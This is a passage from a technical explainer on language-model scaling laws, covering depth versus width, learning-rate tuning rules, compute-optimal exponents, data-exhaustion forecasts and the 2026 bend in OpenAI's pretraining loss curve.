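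The team also looked for a mechanism inside Pythia, a family of open language models. The first and last layers change a model's internal state a great deal. The middle layers each make a small change of similar size, which shrinks as models get deeper. Changes in neighbouring layers point in nearly unrelated directions. This suggests that each layer applies a noisy version of the same correction and that the errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the total error falls as 1/√depth, and because the loss rises with the square of a small error, the loss falls as 1/depth. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly described a deep model as an ensemble of shallow ones to explain why depth might not matter.

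### How one variable can hide depth

Suppose that p and q are both 1. If the aspect ratio stays fixed, N grows as depth³, so depth and width both grow as N^(1/3). The two terms then both fall as N^(−1/3), and a fit of loss against N can't separate them. Liu and colleagues make this calculation and note that the exponent is close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for model size.

If only width grows, it rises as N^(1/2), so the width term falls as N^(−1/2) while the depth term stays constant. A three-term fit would include the depth term in the constant E and give an α of 0.5.

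The size exponent is β/(α+β), so it depends on how the models grow. Liu and Gore argue that β is 1/3, which lies between Hoffmann's original 0.28 and the refitted 0.37. The first row of this table is their result, and the other rows apply the same formula as illustrations, not measurements.

| How the models grow | Width term falls as | Depth term falls as | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width and depth in proportion | N^(−0.33) | N^(−0.33) | 0.50 |
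| Depth as width^0.67, near the best shape | N^(−0.37) | N^(−0.25) | 0.49 |
| Width only | N^(−0.50) | constant | 0.40 |
| Depth only | constant | N^(−1) | 0.25 |

When compute grows a thousandfold, the best model becomes 32 times larger under the first row and 16 times larger under the third. With Hoffmann's β of 0.28, the exponents in those rows become 0.46 and 0.36. Near the best shape, proportional growth gives the highest exponent, so by this formula an odd choice of shapes can't explain the exponents of 0.73 or 0.88 reported in 2020.

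Some scaling studies increase only the width of their models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* uses 2-layer models throughout, and *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers several times, keeps the effective depth at 20 layers. If the formula is right, exponents from such studies should be lower than Chinchilla's even with perfect tuning.

In their position paper, Liu and Gore acknowledge rival theories in which the exponents depend on patterns in the text. In an older theory by Levine and others, which Liu and colleagues discuss, the depth term falls exponentially, so the best depth grows only with the logarithm of width. This prediction is close to the width-only row.

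### Deep models with better tuning

Deep models need smaller optimizer steps, so a fair test of depth has to scale the training settings with depth. Dey and colleagues did this with CompleteP, the rule that multiplies each layer's output by 1/depth. They trained 7 to 10 shapes at each of three sizes, with 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion layer weights, and gave every model 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned the settings on a 2-layer model and carried them over to the deeper ones by rule. These are the losses at the largest size:

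| Shape | muP, which adjusts for width only | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 (the best shape) | 2.302 | 2.286 |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.330 |
| Handicap of the deep model | 0.084 | 0.044 |

Compared with muP, CompleteP saved 11.8% of the compute at the best shape and 34.4% at 179 layers. The best shape was the same under both rules, and the 179-layer model still had a higher loss than the 32-layer one. About half of the 179-layer model's disadvantage under muP therefore came from tuning. The remaining 0.044 nats is an upper limit on the loss caused by the shape itself, since settings chosen on a 2-layer model may still be imperfect at 179 layers.

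Tuning accounted for a smaller share of the handicap in smaller models, which the team trained on 200 tokens per parameter. CompleteP cut the handicap of a 125-layer model with 300 million layer weights from 0.086 to 0.054, but that of a 63-layer model with 50 million layer weights only from 0.106 to 0.091.

The better rule also made the loss less sensitive to departures from the best shape. At 1.5 billion layer weights, models with an aspect ratio as low as 11.8 stayed within 1% of the best loss, while the limit under muP was 38.7. Depth-muP, which kept the best learning rate steady in the hypersphere experiments with another optimizer, did worse than plain muP here.

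### Does the formula hold for extreme shapes?

Liu and Gore estimate from the Chinchilla runs that the best aspect ratio is about 64. They calculate that ratios from roughly 20 to 180 raise the reducible part of the loss by less than 5%, and give this as the reason Kaplan and colleagues saw little effect of shape. But the widest model in the 2020 test had an aspect ratio of about 715, far outside that range.

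By a rough calculation, depth affected loss less than Liu and Gore's derivation implies. At about 1.5 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula puts the size term at 0.31 nats. If a third of that comes from depth at the best shape, as Liu and Gore derive, the 6-layer model's loss should have been about 0.3 nats, or 12%, higher than the 48-layer model's. The measured difference was at most 3%. The 179-layer model's loss should have been about 0.2 nats higher than the best shape's, but with CompleteP it was 0.044 higher.

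The formula therefore overstates the penalty for extreme shapes by a factor of about four in both directions, although the data and training recipes differ between these studies. It fits the Chinchilla runs well because those models all have similar proportions. If shape matters less than the formula implies, the exponent for width-only growth is probably between 0.40 and 0.50.

### How fast should depth grow?

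Researchers who search for the best model shape at each size disagree about whether depth or width should grow faster. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small models that read raw bytes in 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 40 at the largest. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 models of up to 7 billion parameters and concluded that width should grow much faster than depth.

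| Study | Best width grows as | Best depth grows as | Settings scaled for depth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Gore, formula | N^0.33 | N^0.33 | does not apply |
| Dey and colleagues, from their best shapes | N^0.40 | N^0.20 | yes |
| Sun and colleagues | N^0.27 | N^0.46 | no |
| Fahim and Karim, converted from compute | N^0.43 | N^0.15 | no |

The last row is the least reliable. Fahim and Karim used one peak learning rate, 0.0003, and one random seed for every shape. At about 7 billion parameters, their 64-layer model was 0.12 nats worse than their 32-layer one. That gap is larger than the one Dey and colleagues saw at 179 layers without any depth rule.

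In another of Fahim and Karim's tests, going from 16 to 24 layers at the same width raised the loss from 3.435 to 3.468, and going to 32 lowered it to 3.441. A deeper network can match a shallower one by leaving its extra layers idle, so a higher loss points to a training problem. Fahim and Karim blame weak gradients in the early layers. Their exponents for width and depth together imply that the best N grows as C^0.80, which is close to the 2020 law. But the confidence interval for their estimate of how fast the loss falls with size includes zero.

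Poor tuning is a less obvious explanation for the result of Sun and colleagues, because it usually hurts deep models and their deep models did well. They caution that they matched their models on parameter count but not on compute, and didn't tune separately for each depth. Their byte-level models also have very small vocabulary tables, so the result may not carry over to models with ordinary tokenizers.

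McLeish and colleagues trained 22 Gemstones models with 3 to 80 layers and aspect ratios from about 3 to 320. They found that deeper models reached a lower loss for the same number of FLOPs, while wider models did so for the same number of GPU hours. Their software splits each layer across several GPUs but doesn't assign different layers to different GPUs, which favours wide models. Dey and colleagues write that this project favoured shallower models, but in the published version that finding applies only to GPU time.

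The Gemstones also show how much a size exponent can move when shapes vary. Few of the 22 models are the best choice at any budget, so the fitted line rests on a small number of points. These exponents come from fitting a line to the best models, with embeddings counted:

| Checkpoints used in the fit | Size exponent |
|---|---|
| All, constant learning rate | 0.458 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 |
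| Over 120 billion tokens | 0.799 |
| Runs at half the learning rate | 0.513 |
| Runs with a final decay to zero | 0.597 |

The 0.799 is probably an artefact, because if a fit excludes every run shorter than 120 billion tokens, a larger compute budget can only be used for a larger model. The long warmup in 2020 had a similar effect, since it made small models need extra tokens.

The last row seems to conflict with the view that learning-rate decay hardly affects the exponent. Decay raised the exponent by 0.14, or by about 0.10 compared with undecayed runs of similar length, while Porian and colleagues found that it lowered the exponent by 0.03. But when McLeish and colleagues fitted the three-term formula to the same data, decay changed the exponent by only 0.003. The larger shift therefore seems to depend on which few models the line is fitted to.

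### Do late layers add much?

Several groups argue that language models waste their depth. Liu and colleagues summarize this work as finding that many layers are redundant and that models keep working when researchers delete or reorder some of them. McLeish and colleagues reply with benchmark scores for their billion-parameter models, where accuracy at a similar compute budget rose from 8 layers to 18 and again from 18 to 36.

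The 1/depth formula is compatible with both findings. Adding a 33rd layer lowers the depth term by only 3%, or about 0.003 nats in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Halving the depth at the same width doubles that term, which raises the loss by about 0.1 nats.

Deletion tests also differ from scaling laws because they measure how much a trained model depends on a layer. A developer choosing a model's shape needs to know how well a shallower model would perform if it were trained from scratch and the weights saved by using fewer layers went into extra width.

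The layers are also not all interchangeable. Liu and colleagues traced how the largest Pythia model completes a sentence about where the Space Needle is. An early group of layers gathered what the model had learned about the landmark, and a later group picked out "Seattle". The researchers suggest that averaging happens within such groups.

### Separating depth from tuning

To tell a true depth effect from poor tuning, researchers could train three families of models over a wide range of compute budgets. One family would keep the aspect ratio fixed, another would grow only in width and the third only in depth. Researchers would train each model twice, once with settings copied from a small model and once with a learning rate tuned for its own shape and run length. Each comparison would also need several random seeds, because the differences in loss are a few hundredths of a nat.

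If tuning causes the gaps between shapes, a finer search should shrink them and give the families nearly the same size exponent. If depth has its own effect, some of the gap should remain, and the width-only exponent should stay below the fixed-ratio one by up to 0.1.

Existing studies each have part of this design. Dey and colleagues scaled their settings for depth, but trained the models in their main comparison on 20 tokens per parameter, so they can't estimate a size exponent. McLeish and colleagues trained models of many shapes for many run lengths, but they set the learning rate by one rule and tested only one alternative, half that rate.

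## What do these differences do to forecasts?

An error in the size exponent has little effect near the compute budgets a study covered, but its effect grows as forecasts extend further beyond them. If compute grows by a factor r and the exponent is too high by δ, the predicted model is too large by a factor of r^δ, and its training text is too short by the same factor.

Going from 10^21 FLOPs to Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10^23 multiplies compute by 588. An exponent of 0.73 then gives 105 times the parameters and 5.6 times the tokens, while 0.50 gives about 24 times each. This table starts both rules from the same model, with 20 tokens per parameter:

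| Size exponent | 10^21 FLOPs | 5.88 × 10^23 FLOPs | 10^26 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.9 billion parameters, 58 billion tokens | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 910 billion, 18 trillion |
| 0.73 | the same | 303 billion, 323 billion | 12.9 trillion, 1.3 trillion |

The middle column nearly reproduces the parameter and token counts of DeepMind's two models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla's figures follow from the assumed 20 tokens per parameter, but the calculation was not fitted to Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The last column uses a round compute figure for a very large modern run, since leading developers rarely disclose theirs. At that scale the two rules differ by a factor of 14 in both parameters and tokens.

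Small errors in the split raise the loss only slightly, because the loss is nearly flat around the best split. The next table uses Epoch AI's refit of the 2022 formula and assumes the true exponent is 0.50. The compute columns show how many times more compute the badly split run needs to match the best split.

| Exponent too high by | Model too large by, at Chinchilla's budget | Compute needed | Model too large by, at 10^26 FLOPs | Compute needed |
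|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.1× | 1.01× | 1.3× | 1.02× |
| 0.05 | 1.4× | 1.04× | 1.8× | 1.12× |
| 0.10 | 1.9× | 1.16× | 3.2× | 1.6× |
| 0.23 | 4.3× | 2.1× | 14× | 9.3× |

The spread in exponents among careful recent studies, roughly 0.45 to 0.58, would make a developer use at most about a third more compute, even at 10^26 FLOPs. The gap between the 2020 and 2022 laws makes a much larger difference, especially if the 2020 rule starts from its own best size at 10^21 FLOPs, 4.7 billion parameters. The rule then gives about 490 billion parameters at Chinchilla's budget, and the compute penalty there rises from 2.1 to 3.6 times.

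### The breakdown predicted in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues forecast that their compute-optimal rule would start to conflict with their rule for avoiding overfitting at roughly 10^4 petaflop-days (8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs), 10^12 parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They also speculated that 1.7 nats was close to the true unpredictability of the text and that models would stop improving there.

That budget is only one and a half times Chinchilla's, and developers passed it long ago. The laws failed before the collision because the best models were much smaller than the rule implied. Under the 2022 rule the collision never happens, because tokens grow in proportion to parameters, which is faster than the N^0.74 that the overfitting rule requires. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters were already well above the overfitting rule's minimum.

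The 2020 law also forecast the loss itself. With the best split and small batches, and with C in petaflop-days,

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

so every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%, without end. The 2022 formula instead has a floor, E. Here are the three forecasts for a run with the best split:

| Compute (FLOPs) | 2020 law | 2022 formula, original constants | 2022 formula, Epoch AI's refit |
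|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 5.88 × 10^23 | 1.71 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The agreement in the first row is partly luck, because the two studies used different text and tokenizers. At a scale five orders of magnitude larger, the forecasts differ by more than half a nat, so a good match at one scale guarantees little about another. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data, though they wrote that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

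The floor therefore matters more than the size exponent for loss forecasts. In the last row, the refit predicts a loss only about 0.06 nats above its floor of 1.82, and that floor has a standard error of 0.03.

### When does the text run out?

Text lasts a very long time under a scaling law that puts most new compute into larger models, but runs short soon under one that splits new compute evenly between model size and tokens. If the best model size grows as C^a and the best number of tokens as C^(1−a), where C is compute, then using s times as much text takes s^(1/(1−a)) times as much compute. Doubling the text therefore takes 13 times as much compute when a is 0.73, and four times as much when a is 0.50.

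To turn this into dates, suppose a developer has 100 trillion tokens of usable text, trains with 10^26 FLOPs today and quadruples its compute every year. These are assumptions for comparing the laws. All rows start from the 2.9-billion-parameter model above, except the last, which uses *MiniCPM*'s recommendation.

| Law | Compute at which the best run needs all the text | Years away |
|---|---|---|
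| Exponent 0.73 | 10^33 FLOPs | 11.6 |
| Exponent 0.55 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 3.7 |
| Exponent 0.50, 20 tokens per parameter | 3 × 10^27 | 2.5 |
| Exponent 0.45 | 8 × 10^26 | 1.5 |
| Exponent 0.50, 192 tokens per parameter | 3 × 10^26 | 0.8 |

The choice between the 2020 and 2022 laws shifts the forecast date for running out of training text by nine years. The remaining disagreement among newer studies shifts it by a year or two, and a law's level matters about as much as its exponent. Developers who train small models on extra text will run out sooner than any of these compute-optimal rules imply.

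Training on the same text more than once delays the date when the text runs out. Chai and Xiong found that models gain from about five passes over a fixed pool. If all five passes were as good as fresh text, the pool would support 25 times more compute at an exponent of 0.50, or another 2.3 years of growth. This is an upper estimate because later passes help less.

Better text also changes the calculation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public text collections and model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOPs, the newer text was worth 12 times as much compute and the newer recipes 3.7 times. If tokens scale with compute at an exponent of 0.50, a 12-fold reduction in compute cuts the tokens needed for the same result by a factor of about 3.5. But stricter filtering also leaves less text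 to train on, so forecasters have to specify what quality of text they are counting.

### A loss curve that bent in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models, which have been pretrained on text but not trained further. It measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use this loss, also called log-perplexity, as a shared measure for safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

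In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the 13 published models, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

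The forecast depends heavily on which line is used. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from a loss of 0.76, the steep line reaches 0.69 in about five months, while the shallow one takes more than three years.

METR compares the new pace with the 2022 to 2025 trend and with standard scaling laws, which would suggest a slowdown because they include a floor below which the loss cannot fall. If compute quadruples every year, the refitted 2022 formula cuts the reducible loss, the part above that floor, by about 22% a year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last.

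### Could better training explain it without a new law?

A scaling law relates loss to compute for a fixed training recipe, while OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. The chart's curve bends whenever a developer speeds up its spending or improves its recipe, even if the law stays the same.

How large a change this takes depends on the floor, which nobody outside OpenAI knows for this code. Suppose the loss starts at 0.90 and the reducible part falls as compute to the power 0.178, as in the refit. The table gives the yearly growth in effective compute, meaning actual compute multiplied by gains in efficiency, that each pace requires:

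| Assumed floor | Loss falls 0.022 a year | Loss falls 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15× | 2.9× |
| 0.4 | 1.3× | 8× |
| 0.6 | 1.5× | 61× |

With a floor of 0.4 or below, fast growth can explain the 2026 pace without a new scaling law. Patel and Han's gains multiply to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. If recipes and text kept improving at that rate, actual compute would have to grow about 4.3 times a year to reach the factor of 8. With a floor of 0.6, ordinary growth couldn't explain the pace. The exponent comes from general text in 2022, and code may scale differently.

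The other column is odder, because effective compute growth of only 15% to 50% a year would mean that a leading developer was scaling pretraining very slowly. That fits the account in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research and unused compute in quick succession from about March 2026. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) likewise points to the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

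Anthropic's data lend this some support. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

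A change in training method can also bend a scaling curve by repairing a fault that grows with scale. In the hypersphere experiment, for example, a single learning rate made the loss level off. A developer who fixed that fault between two models would see a sudden improvement on its chart.

The other is a method whose benefit rises with compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^20 FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Such a method makes the curve of loss against compute steeper, and a law fitted to small runs would underestimate the slope. Patel and Han's figure for model recipes may be too low for the same reason.

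The training mix could also matter, because the test text is code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, lists how much code to include among the less glamorous sources of progress. More code in training should lower the loss on code, with less effect on other text. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, which would separate faster growth in compute from better training recipes.

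Some of the bend may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase points to the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o as a possible cause. A tokenizer that splits the same code into fewer tokens raises the loss per token even when the model predicts equally well, so the new tokenizer could have hidden progress in the flat years. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small.

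Whatever its cause, the bend in loss does not clearly show up in what the models can do. Techkoll reports that two broad capability indices, from Epoch AI and METR, show no break at the same time. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. Kaplan says that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its answers, brought large gains in capability at large scale but almost no change in loss. A scaling law for pretraining loss is therefore a weaker guide to a finished model's abilities than it was in 2020.

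### Checks on a published exponent

A forecaster can test much of an exponent's reliability from the details in a paper, before running anything.

1. Compare the length of the best run at each budget with the length of the warmup. If the best runs at the small budgets end just after the warmup, the fit should leave those budgets out.

2. Look at how the study set the learning rate and batch size for the smallest and largest models. A cheap test is to retrain both at half and double the rate. If either loss improves by more than about 0.015 nats, the tuning error is as large as the effect of doubling the best model size, and the minimum may be in the wrong place.

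3. Recompute the sizes from the listed depths and widths. For a standard transformer, the head's share of the compute is about V / (V + 12 × depth × width), where V is the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 64% for a model of 6 layers and width 384, and 8% for one of 24 layers and width 2,048. A study that omits the head can be nearly right for the second model and badly wrong for the first.

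4. Divide the largest budget by the smallest. Suppose the best size is 20% too low at one end and 20% too high at the other. Over a 500-fold range, like that of the 2022 IsoFLOP study, the slope comes out 0.065 too high. Over a tenfold range it is 0.18 too high. Then divide the planned budget by the study's largest and raise the result to the power of the likely error, which gives the factor by which the forecast could miss.

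5. See whether the planned model falls inside the range of depths and proportions in the study. If the models grew only in width, the exponent may be lower than for a family that also gets deeper. If the planned model is much deeper than any in the fit, its learning rate needs a depth rule or a fresh search, or the run may miss the predicted loss even at the right size.
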